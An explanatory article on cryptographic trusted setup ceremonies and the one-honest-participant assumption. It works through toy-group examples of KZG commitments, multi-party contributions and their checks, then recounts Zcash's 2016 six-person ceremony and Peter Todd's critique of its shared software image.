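# Trusted setup ceremonies and the one-honest-participant assumption

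## What is a trusted setup, and what could someone do with its secret?

A trusted setup is a procedure that uses a secret number to generate the public parameters of a cryptographic system. Everyone who uses the system relies on those parameters, and the system is safe only if nobody knows the secret after the procedure ends. Several popular kinds of zero-knowledge proof need a trusted setup. These setups matter most in cryptocurrencies. Wang, Cohney and Bonneau note in their survey *SoK*, which lists more than 40 setups, that a compromise of some of them would put billions of dollars at risk. When several parties carry out the procedure together and each adds a secret, practitioners call it a setup ceremony.

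### Proving a payment without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the data behind it. On an ordinary blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep synchronized, everyone can see that one address sent five coins to another and can check that the sender had them. Zcash, a cryptocurrency that started in 2016, offers payments that hide the sender, the recipient and the amount. The computers that keep the ledger can't check these details directly, so the sender attaches a proof that, roughly, the sender owns coins that entered the system earlier, has not spent them before, and is paying out exactly as much as is going in. The computers check the proof and record the payment without learning who paid whom.

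Zcash uses a SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) for this, which is a short, quickly checked proof that the prover sends as a single message. Short proofs are especially useful on a blockchain because thousands of computers have to store and check each one. A proof in Groth16, a widely used SNARK, consists of three group elements and takes up about 200 bytes, however complicated the statement is.

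To use a SNARK, a programmer first turns the statement to be proved into a circuit, a list of equations that encodes it. The rule that a payment cannot pay out more than it takes in becomes something like in1 + in2 − out1 − out2 = 0. The rule that a number b is either 0 or 1 becomes b × (b − 1) = 0. A real payment needs many thousands of such equations, and proving the statement means proving knowledge of numbers that satisfy all of them.

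Soundness means that nobody can produce an accepted proof of a false statement. In a payment system that hides amounts, only soundness prevents people from creating money for themselves, because no one can add up the amounts to check.

### The reference string

Provers and verifiers of a SNARK share a set of public parameters, the reference string (SRS or CRS in the literature). In the systems that need a trusted setup it is typically a list of powers. The maker picks a random number tau and an element g of a cyclic group, meaning a set of elements in which g, g^2, g^3 and so on run through every member before returning to the start. The maker then publishes

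g^tau, g^(tau^2), g^(tau^3), …, g^(tau^k)

and destroys tau. The number tau is the setup secret, which practitioners like to call toxic waste.

A toy version uses g = 64 and multiplication modulo 607, which keeps only the remainder after division by 607. The powers of 64 then form a cycle of 101 elements, so exponents count modulo 101. With tau = 10, the first two entries of the list are 64^10, which is 288, and 64^100, which is 313. Anyone can recover tau from 288 by trying exponents until one gives 288.

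Real systems use points on an elliptic curve as group elements and exponents of about 255 bits, so tau has nearly 10^77 possible values. Computing g^tau from tau still takes only a few hundred multiplications, using repeated squaring. Recovering tau from g^tau is the discrete logarithm problem. On a well-chosen curve, the number of steps the best general methods need is about the square root of the group's size. Here that is more than 10^38 steps, far more than any computer can perform.

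This is true only of known methods, and events in December 2026 qualified it further. On 6 December the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, warned that today's computers could attack a cryptographic system behind privacy applications such as Tornado Cash. *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reports that the foundation urged Tornado Cash users to withdraw their funds but considered Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets safe. On the same day, EconoTimes' *Buterin Flags Nation-State Risk to Ethereum Validator Signatures* reported that Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin believes the curve BLS12-381 has left the "comfortable security range" and may be within reach of nation-states. Ethereum's own reference string uses that curve.

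Days before the warnings, US agencies had announced that discoveries by AI companies affect some cryptography now in use but do not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Anthropic (2026) then stated that its researchers and OpenAI's had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. Quantum computers are an older worry. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses the term "on-setup attack" for using a quantum computer to calculate the secret from the public parameters. This attack needs no leak, so it works however carefully the makers erased tau. The rest of this section assumes a curve on which computing discrete logarithms is still infeasible.

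### What a pairing is for

Anyone can add hidden exponents, because g^a × g^b = g^(a+b). Multiplying two hidden exponents is another matter, and on most curves nobody knows how to do it. Some curves have a pairing, a map e with the property

e(g^a, g^b) = e(g, g)^(ab).

The pairing's result lies in a different group, so hidden numbers can be multiplied this way only once. One multiplication is enough for a verifier to check a good deal about them while they stay hidden. For instance, e(g^(tau^2), g) and e(g^tau, g^tau) both equal e(g, g)^(tau^2). Anyone can compare these two values, and do the same for later entries in the list, to confirm that the exponents are powers of a single number. The check doesn't show who knows that number.

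Why use a list that has a secret in it at all? One can make group elements with no known relation to each other by hashing some public text, and nobody then holds anything dangerous. Buterin explains the drawback in *How do trusted setups work?* (2022). If the entries are unrelated, changing any one of them changes what a proof means, so the verifier has to take every entry into account, and checking time grows with the length of the list. With successive powers of one number, the verifier can rely on the relation between entries and finish in constant time. The price is that nobody can get from g^tau to g^(tau^2) without knowing tau, so at some moment the secret had to exist, whole or in pieces. (Transparent proof systems do without it, usually at a cost in proof size or checking time.)

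### The KZG commitment

In a SNARK, the prover encodes the numbers that satisfy the circuit as polynomials. The circuit's equations hold exactly when a certain relation holds between these polynomials, and the verifier tests that relation at a random point. The test is reliable only if the prover fixes the polynomials before learning the point, which a polynomial commitment ensures. *Constant-Size Commitments to Polynomials and Their Applications* (Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg, 2010) introduced the best-known commitment scheme, called KZG.

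To commit to a polynomial f, the prover computes C = g^(f(tau)) without needing to know tau. For f(X) = X^2 + 3, the prover takes g^(tau^2) from the reference string and multiplies it by g^3. In the toy group, this gives 313 × 64^3 = 454. The commitment is a single group element whatever the degree of f, and it takes 48 bytes on BLS12-381.

Later the prover claims that f(z) = y for some point z. If the claim is true, f(X) − y is zero at X = z, and so X − z divides it without remainder. The prover does the division, gets a polynomial q(X) = (f(X) − y) / (X − z), and publishes g^(q(tau)) as the proof. Write W for the exponent q(tau). The verifier has to check that

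W × (tau − z) = f(tau) − y

and does so "in the exponent", by testing whether e(g^W, g^tau / g^z) equals e(C / g^y, g). The verifier never sees W, tau or f(tau) as numbers.

If the claim is false, the division leaves a remainder, so q is not a polynomial and the prover cannot compute the proof from the published list. The equation above still has a solution W for every y, true or false. The only obstacle is that finding g^W for a false y requires information about tau.

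Kate and colleagues make this precise by assuming that nobody who has the list of powers can feasibly produce a number c together with g^(1/(tau + c)). This assumption is called strong Diffie-Hellman. If a cheat had two accepted proofs at the same point z, g^W for the value y and g^W' for a different value y', dividing the first by the second would give g^((y' − y)/(tau − z)). The cheat knows y' − y, so they could remove it from the exponent to get g^(1/(tau − z)), which the assumption rules out. As long as the assumption holds, a commitment opens to only one value at each point, a property cryptographers call binding.

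### A forgery modulo 101

With f(X) = X^2 + 3 and tau = 10 as before, the verifier asks for the value at z = 2. The correct answer is y = 7. An honest prover divides f(X) − 7 = X^2 − 4 by X − 2, gets X + 2, and publishes g^(tau + 2). The prover computes this from the list as 288 × 64^2, which reduces to 247. The exponent W is 12, but the honest prover has no way of knowing that.

Someone who does know tau wants to forge a proof that f(2) = 50. Since f(10) = 103, which is 2 modulo 101, the right-hand side of the verifier's equation is 2 − 50 = −48, or 53 modulo 101. The left-hand side is W × 8, so the forger must divide 53 by 8 modulo 101. This is the same as multiplying 53 by 38, because 8 × 38 = 304, which is 1 modulo 101. The result is W = 95, and the forger publishes 64^95, which is 252.

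| | Claimed f(2) | W | Published proof | W × 8 mod 101 | 2 − y mod 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest prover | 7 | 12 | 247 | 96 | 96 |
| Forger who knows tau | 50 | 95 | 252 | 53 | 53 |

The verifier accepts both, and the same two lines of arithmetic produce a proof for any of the 101 possible values.

Someone who knows tau can also find a second polynomial with the same commitment. *How do trusted setups work?* points out that a commitment to P(x) is equally a commitment to P(x) − x + tau. In the toy example, the second polynomial is X^2 − X + 13, which also equals 2 at X = 10 and so has the same commitment, 454, but equals 15 at X = 2. A prover who does not know tau could find such a polynomial only by luck. Two different polynomials of degree n agree in at most n places, so the odds are at most 2 in 101 for the toy example and less than one in 10^68 for a 255-bit group and a polynomial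 of degree 2^28, about 270 million.

### False proofs and old secrets

Knowing tau "completely undermines the binding property" of KZG commitments, as Wang and colleagues put it, and with it the soundness of every SNARK built on them. Groth16 does not use KZG commitments, but its reference string contains secrets of the same kind, and exposing them has the same effect. Someone who holds the secret can prove that a payment balances when nothing went in and a million coins came out, and the ledger's computers will run their usual check and accept the proof. Bottinelli (2020) stresses in *Security Considerations of zk-SNARK Parameter Multi-Party Computation* that such counterfeiting could go unnoticed. Hidden amounts, in systems that use them, make it harder to detect.

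Tornado Cash users put coins into a common pool and later withdraw them to a fresh address, with a proof that they made one of the deposits. According to *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, an attacker with the secret could withdraw more than they had deposited. Honest depositors would presumably discover the theft eventually, when they found the pool empty.

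Someone who holds the secret still can't see other people's payments. *How To Generate SNARK Parameters Securely*, a statement from before the 2016 launch of Zcash by Electric Coin Company, the company behind it, states that a leak would allow counterfeiting but leave users' privacy intact. The toy example shows part of the reason. Someone who knows tau = 10 can work out from the commitment 454 that f(10) = 2, but this gives them only one point on the curve of f, and 10,201 polynomials of degree two or less pass through that point. Provers in a zero-knowledge SNARK mix in enough random terms that the few values they reveal never determine the rest.

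A more general argument also shows that genuine proofs reveal no private data, even to someone who holds tau. To show that a proof system is zero-knowledge, cryptographers describe how someone with tau, but none of the private data, could produce proofs indistinguishable from genuine ones. Those proofs cannot contain private data because their maker had none, so genuine proofs cannot reveal any either. The same argument explains why nobody can identify a forgery by inspecting it. The argument assumes that the reference string has the proper form, which the pairing checks can establish, and it covers only the proofs. A payment system also encrypts messages between users, and a break in that encryption would be a separate problem.

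### One maker

In the simplest trusted setup, one person picks tau, publishes the list and deletes tau. Academic papers often assume that such a person exists. Bottinelli observes that this assumption is more controversial in real deployments, because the chance to counterfeit large sums might be enough to make many third parties dishonest.

Even an honest maker could let the secret leak. It is 32 bytes long, short enough to copy out by hand, and it stays useful to an attacker for as long as anyone uses the reference string. An attacker would only need to break into the maker's computer once or find a forgotten backup. Wang and colleagues describe a lone maker as a single point of failure, exposed to targeted attacks. They add that the maker generally cannot prove the secret was deleted, because digital data could always have been copied first.

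Somebody who receives a hidden payment accepts it because the ledger's computers verified a proof. Those computers rely on the soundness of the SNARK, which holds only if nobody has tau. The maker's word that nobody has it is the system's trust root, the claim that the other checks depend on and that people accept without checking. Zcash's developers were not willing to let a currency depend on one person's word, and planned to divide the making of tau among several people so that a forger would need all of their secrets.

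## How can several parties make the parameters without anyone learning the secret?

Several people can make tau together if each picks a number alone and tau is the product of those numbers. Suppose Alice picks 5, Bob picks 7 and Carol picks 9. In the toy group from the previous section, where exponents count modulo 101, tau is 5 × 7 × 9 = 315, which reduces to 12. The three can publish g^12, g^(12^2) and so on without any of them learning that tau is 12.

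The parties have to take turns. If Alice published g^5 and Bob separately published g^7, nobody could combine the two into g^35, because that would mean multiplying two hidden exponents. (A pairing would not help, since its result can't serve as an entry in the list.) But Bob can compute g^35 by raising Alice's g^5 to the power 7, which requires him to know only his own number.

### The update rule

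A coordinator, in practice a server, queues the participants and passes the reference string from one to the next. It starts with tau = 1, so every element of the string is simply g. Each participant then makes a contribution:

1. Draw a random number r, other than zero.
2. Raise the first element to the power r, the second to r^2, and in general the i-th to r^i.
3. Publish the new string together with a proof of knowing r.
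4. Erase r, along with the random data that produced it.

If the i-th element was g^(tau^i) before, it is now g^((r × tau)^i). The participant has changed the string's secret from tau to r × tau without needing to know tau.

Here is the whole ceremony for a string of three elements, with g = 64 and multiplication modulo 607.

| | r | Exponents (hidden) | Elements (public) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1, 1, 1 | 64, 64, 64 |
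| Alice | 5 | 5, 25, 24 | 100, 352, 309 |
| Bob | 7 | 35, 13, 51 | 7, 26, 8 |
| Carol | 9 | 12, 43, 11 | 247, 451, 222 |

Bob receives 100, 352 and 309 and raises them to the powers 7, 49 and 343. This multiplies the hidden exponents by the same numbers. For example, 25 × 49 is 1225, which is 13 modulo 101. (The first element he produces is 7, the same as his secret, by coincidence.) Carol's exponents are 12, 43 and 11, the first three powers of 12 modulo 101, since 12^2 = 144 reduces to 43 and 12^3 = 1728 reduces to 11. The order of the participants doesn't affect the result.

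### What two colluders know

Suppose Alice and Carol are secretly working together, and Bob has erased his number, r. Alice and Carol know that tau is 5 × 9 × r = 45r modulo 101, but only Bob ever had r. Each possible tau comes from exactly one r, which is 9 × tau modulo 101, because 45 × 9 = 405, which is 1 modulo 101. So tau = 1 would need r = 9, tau = 2 would need r = 18, and the true value, tau = 12, needs r = 108, which is 7 modulo 101.

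If Bob drew r uniformly from 1 to 100, all 100 non-zero values of tau are equally likely, and Alice and Carol can't narrow them down by combining their secrets. The same would be true if a thousand participants pooled their secrets and only Bob kept his private.

But the colluders also have the published strings, which determine tau completely. Bob turned 100 into 7, so they can compute 100^1, 100^2, 100^3 and so on until they get 7 on the seventh try. Discrete logarithms are trivial to compute at this size, so the toy ceremony doesn't protect the secret. The published strings in a real ceremony also determine tau, but the group is so large that nobody can feasibly recover it with the same search.

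### The participant who starts over

Suppose Carol instead ignores Bob's string and publishes the powers of her own 9, which are 308, 559 and 117. The result is a well-formed reference string, but its secret is 9, which Carol knows, and Alice's and Bob's contributions are gone. Bottinelli describes the two-party version of this attack and notes that, without further precautions, nobody could tell that the parameters had been generated dishonestly. This is the attack a ceremony most needs to stop, because it lets the last participant undo everyone else's work with no extra effort.

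The proof stops this because Carol has to show that she knows r, the power to which she raised Bob's first element. For her replacement string, r is 32, because 35 × 32 = 1120, which is 9 modulo 101. But Carol can't find 32 without knowing Bob's 35. More generally, anyone who knew both the new secret and r could divide the new secret by r to get the old one. So a participant with a valid proof can know the new secret only if they already knew the old one.

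One way to prove knowledge of r without revealing it is a classic method named after the cryptographer Claus Schnorr. According to *Lite-PoT* (Ng, Moreno-Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), the method is used in an earlier design, *Powers-of-Tau to the People* (Nikolaenko, Ragsdale and colleagues, 2022), which replaces the coordinator with a program on a blockchain. Suppose Carol is honest after all and has used r = 9 to turn Bob's 7 into 247.

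- Carol picks a one-time random number, say 20, and publishes 7^20, which is 573.
- Hashing the published values produces a challenge that she could not choose, say 3.
- She answers with 20 + 3 × 9 = 47.
- Anyone can now check that 7^47 equals 573 × 247^3. Both are 550.

The answer 47 reveals nothing about r, because any other r would give the same answer with a different one-time number. But Carol almost certainly had to know r to produce it. If the challenge had been 4, the right answer would have been 56, and anyone able to give both answers could subtract 47 from 56 to get r, which is 9. So anyone who can answer every challenge can work out r. A cheat who doesn't know r could still succeed by guessing the challenge in advance, which would work one time in 101 in the toy group, but the chance is negligible in a real group.

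Pairings allow a shorter proof. *How do trusted setups work?* describes one where the participant publishes g^r, and anyone can use a pairing to check that the new first element is the old one raised to the power r. To cheat, Carol would have to publish g^32, which she cannot compute.

*Snarky Ceremonies*, by Kohlweiss, Maller and colleagues, examines a related proof from the most widely used ceremony protocol, in which the participant also raises a freshly hashed group element to the power r. The proof's original security analysis did not consider that an attacker in a ceremony sees other people's proofs and strings, and might use them to fake a proof. The paper shows that a slightly modified version withstands this attack too.

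### What anyone can check

The transcript is the public record of all contributions. The coordinator checks each contribution as it arrives, and anyone can repeat the checks later. A participant who submits an invalid contribution gains little. SECBIT Labs' *KZG10 Ceremony Audit Report* (2022), on software written for Ethereum's ceremony, explains that the coordinator discards the invalid contribution and gives the previous string to the next person in the queue.

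A checker can confirm that every string builds on the one before it using only each string's first element and the proofs that link these elements. In the example, the checker follows the chain from 64 to 100 to 7 to 247. The checker then needs to test the structure of only the final string.

The structure test uses the pairing comparison from the previous section to confirm that the exponents are successive powers of one number. Without it, a participant could publish a wrong element and make the parameters unusable for honest provers. For example, if Carol published g^50 in second place, where g^43 should be, an honest prover could not convince the verifier of the true claim that f(2) = 7 for the earlier polynomial f(X) = X^2 + 3. The honest proof has the exponent 12 + 2 = 14, so the left-hand side of the verifier's equation is 14 × 10 = 140, which reduces to 39, while the right-hand side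 is 50 + 3 − 7 = 46. The two sides differ, so the verifier would reject a correct proof.

A long string would need thousands of these comparisons. Buterin's article describes a shortcut that combines all the elements with random weights and compares just once. A malformed string could pass only if its errors happened to cancel under weights its maker could not predict.

The checker also has to make sure that nobody contributed zero. Raising every element to the power 0 turns them all into 1, so everyone can see that tau is 0. No later participant can repair this, because zero times anything is zero. Sigma Prime's *KZG Powers Of Tau Ceremony Review* (2023), a security review of Ethereum's ceremony software, found that the check could fail. The decoder ignored error messages, so it turned 96 zero bytes, which are not a valid encoding, into g^0. The check looked only for the proper encoding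 of g^0, so it accepted the contribution. Sigma Prime rated the bug critical because one such contribution would have made the ceremony useless, and the developers fixed it.

SECBIT Labs' list includes one more test, which checks that every element belongs to the right group. This test also protects the participants' own secrets. In the toy example, 606 is equivalent to −1 modulo 607 and is not a power of 64. If a malicious Alice passed it to Bob as the first element, he would publish 606 if his secret was odd and 1 if it was even. Elements from larger outside groups can leak more than one bit. A careful participant therefore tests the string before applying r to it.

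### What "honest" asks of a participant

Published versions of the assumption differ in how much they spell out. The Ethereum Foundation's *Announcing KZG Ceremony* (2023) calls the string secure "as long as a single ceremony participant successfully conceals their secret". Nikolaenko and Ragsdale, in *On-Chain Trusted Setup Ceremony*, require a party that behaves honestly, is not compromised and destroys its secret. In full, the assumption is that at least one participant meets four conditions: they draw an unpredictable secret, do not leak it, erase it, and have their contribution included in the final string. If Alice erases a secret that anyone could guess, and Bob draws an unpredictable one but leaks it, neither of them meets all four.

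A draw is unpredictable if an attacker can't guess or reconstruct it. Carol could pick r = 2, which is easy to guess, and still pass every check. Bottinelli warns that a flaw in the random number generator can make the whole ceremony worthless even if every participant behaves well. But the draw doesn't have to be perfectly uniform. Sigma Prime also found that Ethereum's software, when drawing a secret, used only 32 of the 64 random bytes it had prepared, which can make some secrets more likely than others. It rated the flaw low severity, which seems right because there are nearly 10^77 possible secrets.

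The requirement not to leak r covers leaks the participant never notices. For example, malware could copy r while the computer is working. Nikolaenko and Ragsdale mention that a phone can spy on a computer's operations by recording the sound of its processor's vibrations.

Erasing a participant's secret number keeps tau safe even if someone later corrupts that participant, as Wang and colleagues point out. The Ethereum Foundation's word "conceals" is accurate, strictly speaking, because a number left on a disk does no harm if nobody ever finds it. But only erasure ensures that nobody will.

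A participant is honest in the required sense if they draw a good random number, use it and keep no copy of it, whatever their character. A conscientious person whose infected laptop leaks the number does not meet this requirement.

The transcript shows that each participant knew the r behind their contribution and that the contribution went into the final string. It can't show that r was hard to guess, though it does reveal some weak choices, such as r = 1, which leaves the string unchanged. It also can't show that r stayed private or was erased. If Carol had emailed her 9 to a friend before deleting it, the transcript would be the same.

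A transcript can pass all the checks even if the coordinator invented all the participants and made every contribution itself. Buterin therefore recommends that participants post their proofs publicly, for example on a personal website, so that others can match entries in the transcript to people. Someone could still falsely claim another person's entry, but Buterin says people generally don't worry about this, since anyone willing to lie about taking part would also lie about deleting the secret.

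*Trust, But Verify When Using the Powers of Tau* (Baghery, 2025) describes attacks that become possible unless either every end user or every participant verifies the final string. Every participant is needed presumably because nobody knows which one is honest, and the honest one's contribution must not go missing. Baghery cites the original designers' figure of 55 minutes to check a single update, for a circuit with about two million multiplications, and proposes a much faster method. After Ethereum's ceremony, the developers' group PSE Trusted Setup invited the public to verify the transcript on the ceremony's website, where participants could also check their own contributions. Some other ceremonies can no longer be fully checked. Wang and colleagues found many projects that had not kept the intermediate values, and a few that had lost even the final result.

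### The guarantee

If a reference string passes the checks and at least one contributor met all four conditions, nobody with feasible computing power can produce an accepted proof without knowing data that make the statement true. This holds even if all the other participants conspire and choose their secrets after seeing the honest participant's contribution. Kohlweiss and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for Groth16, whose setup has two phases and needs an honest contribution in each. The honest contribution can come anywhere in the order.

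For KZG commitments, Cohen, Doerner and colleagues (2023), in *Guaranteed Output in O(√n) Rounds for Round-Robin Sampling Protocols*, show that a string from such a ceremony is essentially as safe as one from a single trusted maker. A line of algebra shows why. Write h for the honest participant's secret and x for the product of everyone else's, so that tau = hx. The earlier security assumption was that nobody can find a number c together with g^(1/(tau + c)). If the colluders could find such a pair for the final string, they could raise the group element to the power x, which turns it into

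g^(x / (hx + c)) = g^(1 / (h + c/x)).

This is a solution for a string whose only secret is h, with c/x in place of c. So breaking the ceremony's string is no easier than breaking one that the honest participant made alone. The argument works only if the colluders know x, which the proofs of knowledge ensure.

Carol, the last participant, can still try several values of r before publishing and keep one whose result she likes. If she wanted her first element to be even, she would reject r = 2, which gives 49, and r = 3, which gives 343, and keep r = 4, which gives 580. Earlier protocols took steps to prevent this, using advance commitments in 2016 and later a public source of randomness. Kohlweiss et al. and Cohen et al. prove that choosing r this way is harmless for these uses. Carol has influenced the string, but she still doesn't know Bob's 35, so she can't compute tau.

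The security proofs assume that certain problems related to the discrete logarithm are infeasible to solve. The proof by Kohlweiss and colleagues also assumes an idealised attacker, who can build new group elements only by combining ones already seen, and treats the hash function as perfectly random. Someone who could compute discrete logarithms on the curve could recover the secret however many participants were honest. Nikolaenko and Ragsdale add that the mathematics must be correct and the code free of bugs.

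Privacy asks for less: as Kohlweiss and colleagues show, the string only has to pass the checks, even if every single participant was dishonest.

People who use the string don't need to know which participant was honest. They only need to believe that at least one was, which can be easy even if they wouldn't vouch for any particular participant. Kohlweiss and colleagues note that a participant who trusts their own computer can start checking the transcript at their own contribution and ignore everything before it. Bob, for example, would check that his 7 leads to Carol's 247 and that the final string has the right structure, and he would not need to trust Alice or Carol.

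## How was Zcash's 2016 ceremony run, and were its six participants independent?

The six people who made Zcash's first parameters, on 22 and 23 October 2016, each took three turns and had to guard their secrets until the last turn was over, whereas Alice, Bob and Carol could each leave after one turn. The six worked in different places, on newly bought computers that were never connected to a network. But all six computers ran the same software, and one of the participants, the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd, later argued that this made the six of them a single party.

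### Why everyone had to commit and stay

In 2015, *Secure Sampling of Public Parameters for Succinct Zero Knowledge Proofs*, by Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and colleagues, showed how a group could make SNARK parameters safely even if all but one of its members cheated. Zcash used a simpler version of this protocol, which Bowe, Gabizon and Green described in 2017 in *A multi-party protocol for constructing the public parameters of the Pinocchio zk-SNARK*.

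Pinocchio, the SNARK that Zcash first used, has parameters built from eight secrets, including tau. Each participant therefore draws eight random numbers, computes group elements from them, much as Alice computed g^5, and publishes only a hash of the elements. After everyone has published a hash, the participants reveal the elements and use Schnorr's method to prove that they know the numbers behind them. From then on, anyone can check that each participant keeps using the same numbers.

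These commitments stop Carol from trying several values of r and keeping the one whose result she likes. Being able to do this turned out to be harmless in Groth16 and KZG, but the 2015 design was meant to meet a stricter requirement, that the parameters be distributed as if one honest person had drawn them at random.

After committing, the participants take turns, and they need more than one lap. In this design, participants multiply hidden exponents by their secrets during a lap, and anyone can add hidden exponents between laps. Pinocchio's parameters need both operations several times. In the final toy string, tau = 12 and the first two elements are 247 and 451. Anyone can multiply these two elements without knowing a secret to get 316, which is g^(tau + tau^2). But multiplying that exponent by a second shared secret requires all three people to take another turn. If their second numbers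 are 2, 3 and 4, they turn 316 into 308, then 167, then 482.

Generating Zcash's parameters took three laps, far less communication than the alternatives required. Ben-Sasson and colleagues explain that existing implementations that could stay secure when most participants were dishonest needed more rounds of messages for deeper computations, and this computation was hundreds of thousands of steps deep. That many rounds would have been unworkable for people carrying every message by hand between two computers. The 2015 protocol needs 3n + 3 rounds for n participants, or 21 for six.

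The drawback was that nobody could leave before finishing their part in the third lap, because they needed the numbers they had committed to until then. If one person dropped out, the others couldn't finish without that person's secrets and had to start again. As Ben-Sasson and colleagues acknowledge, any participant can stop the protocol by stalling, though everyone can see who did it.

In the October 2016 ceremony, each participant's turn took about an hour in the first lap, two hours in the second and 40 minutes in the third, and the whole ceremony lasted about 27 hours. At that pace, a hundred participants would have had to guard running computers for more than two weeks, so a small group of reliable people was the practical choice.

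### The six witnesses

Zooko Wilcox, the chief executive of the company behind Zcash, took part and picked the other five participants. In Electric Coin Company's *The Design of the Ceremony*, he calls the participants "Witnesses" and says he chose people he trusted to be ethical and careful about security. Andrew Miller, a computer scientist who advised Zcash, and Peter Van Valkenburgh appeared under their own names. Wilcox introduced the other three to them under names he had made up, "Moses Spears", "Fabrice Renault" and "John Dobbertin", so that an eavesdropper wouldn't know whom to attack.

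Spears was Derek Hinch of the security firm NCC Group, which the company had secretly hired to run a station and look for signs of an attack. Renault was Todd, who had been openly sceptical of the ceremony. Wilcox told him that taking part would put him in the best position to criticise it.

Dobbertin remained unidentified until April 2022, when Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor who leaked secret documents, said in a video by the educational group Zcash Media that he had been Dobbertin. Locke (2022), in *Edward Snowden says he’s the mystery man*, and Garfinkle (2022), in *Edward Snowden Revealed As Secret Participant in the Ceremony*, both attribute the identification to Snowden. According to CryptoSlate's *Zcash Media reveals Edward Snowden is John Dobbertin*, he agreed to come forward if Electric Coin Company made clear that he had taken part in the public interest and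 without pay. The main evidence for the identification is Snowden's own statement, but Wilcox, who had recruited Dobbertin, could have contradicted it.

At least three of the six participants had ties to the company behind Zcash. Wilcox ran it, Miller advised it and NCC Group worked for it. Todd, by contrast, was a critic and took no payment beyond his expenses.

### Two days in October

Each station had two computers. The compute node held the secrets, and participants bought it new and removed its wireless card before first switching it on. The network node exchanged data with the coordinator over the internet. Participants burned each incoming message to a DVD, carried it to the compute node, and brought the answer back on another disc.

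The participants used write-once discs, so an attacker who got into a compute node through a malicious message could not erase the message afterwards. The organisers also made a hash chain of all the messages, in which every hash depends on the ones before it. They posted it on Twitter and the Internet Archive and time-stamped it in Bitcoin's blockchain so that nobody could change the record later without being noticed.

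Participants chose their other precautions themselves. Todd wrote a long account of his. He reasoned that a spy would have to get close to his computer, so he ran it in a rented car and drove it around British Columbia. He booked a flight as a decoy, then went to the counter and bought a ticket to a different airport. He picked the car rental company at random, filmed the car whenever he left it, and lined the laptop's box with aluminium foil to block radio signals.

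On Saturday morning, in a motel car park in the town of Hope, the program prompted him to type random text to make his secrets less predictable. He switched off his cameras in case they picked up the sound of the keys, typed the text, and copied the resulting hash to the network node. Then he drove north across a plateau he had chosen because it had good phone reception and was nearly empty, so anyone following him would stand out.

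Todd went last in every lap, so the others had to wait whenever he was delayed. His first turn came after dark on Saturday. His anonymous SIM card had no credit left to upload the result, so he used his normal phone, which revealed his location to anyone with access to the network's records. He then slept for almost 12 hours and found on Sunday morning that the others had been waiting for him for an hour and a half. His connection failed repeatedly during the last upload of the ceremony, and Wilcox demanded to know where he was. He finished in the car park of a visitor centre in Prince George.

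Switching off a compute node should have erased the secrets, which existed only in its memory, but several participants wanted to be surer. Todd took his laptop apart and heated the electronics with a propane torch until everything was black. According to Fortune (2017), Josh Wilcox took an angle grinder to the computer at Zooko Wilcox's station, and Zooko threw the wreckage into a fire pit. Todd had suggested that only some stations destroy their machines, and that those most likely to have been attacked keep theirs so that experts could look for traces.

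### The reporter's phone

Wilcox's station was a hotel room in Boulder, Colorado, and he invited a journalist, Morgen Peck, to watch. She wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *The Crazy Security Behind the Birth of Zcash, the Inside Story* that she could confirm that the computer was new and that nobody sneaked into the room, but that she couldn't audit the software.

On the first evening, Wilcox and Van Valkenburgh were talking on a group call when they noticed an echo. It came from Peck's phone, which was playing the call though she had never knowingly joined it. When Wilcox muted his microphone, the phone played only Van Valkenburgh's voice. When he unmuted it, the phone played his own voice with a lag of perhaps 100 to 200 milliseconds, which suggested that the sound was coming from a server rather than from the room. The echo stopped abruptly as they began to examine the phone. A hacker who later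 inspected it found no explanation.

Eran Tromer, one of the inventors of Zcash's protocol, showed in 2014 that the whine of a laptop's electronics can reveal a decryption key. He told Peck that an attack through her phone was extremely unlikely because modern computers whine at frequencies that a phone's microphone usually can't pick up. His own attacks also relied on feeding the target computer chosen inputs, which in the ceremony would have been recorded on the write-once discs. Tromer worked for the company, so he was not neutral, but other experts could check both reasons.

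Todd later cited the phone as a failure of the ceremony's security and complained that the Zcash team had not answered his questions about it. Allowing a phone in that room seems hard to justify. Still, a spy who had learned everything in Boulder would have had only one-sixth of what they needed. The other five stations, one of which was in a foil-lined box on a highway, would also have had to be broken into.

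### Six copies of one disc

Before the ceremony, Wilcox and Todd discussed having Todd share a station with Michael Perklin. Todd declined because Perklin had already bought the computer. If someone had tampered with it, a second witness would have added nothing, and Todd would have been relying on Perklin's word. Todd thought the ceremony's software failed the same test of independence.

Every compute node started from a copy of the same DVD image, which contained a complete operating system and the ceremony program. Todd had raised this publicly with Wilcox weeks earlier, and in his written account he called it "a massive single point of failure".

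The ceremony could have failed if someone had tampered with the image to make its random numbers predictable. In the toy ceremony, Alice, Bob and Carol would still draw 5, 7 and 9, but the attacker would know all three in advance and could multiply them to get 12. Foil and air gaps wouldn't prevent this, because no information has to leave the computers. The transcript would pass every check, since the participants would have used their numbers correctly. Even Todd's keyboard mashing would help only if the program mixed his typing into the secrets.

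Todd's fullest statement of the problem is a 2018 talk. There Todd, in *Cryptographic hocus-pocus meaning nothing*, went through what was on the disc:

- The script that built the image began with a ready-made copy of Alpine Linux, a small operating system. This meant hundreds of megabytes of binaries, programs already translated into machine code, which nobody could reasonably take apart and inspect. Anyone who controlled that copy of Alpine on that day controlled everything that ran on top of it.
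- The developers had written the ceremony program in the language Rust. The Rust compiler, which turns source code into machine code, was also a binary that somebody had built on a server somewhere. A malicious compiler can add instructions that appear nowhere in the source code.
- The compiler had come out only the day before. The developers adopted it because of a bug in Rust that might have affected security, which to Todd was itself a worrying sign.
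- The build script asked for the "stable" version of Rust without giving a version number. The stable version changes regularly, so anyone who ran the script later would get a different compiler and could not expect to produce the same image. Todd pointed out that fixing this would have meant changing one line.
- Some people did try to reproduce the image, but they ran into a broken web address in the build system.

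Todd admitted that he didn't know what his own compute node had done, and doubted that anyone did. He said the six stations were "essentially one party, one piece of software that we all ran." He had already temporarily withdrawn his written account in late 2017 because he thought the ceremony did not deserve to be called a multi-party computation. By the time of the talk, he thought he might prefer a setup run by one party who openly asked for trust.

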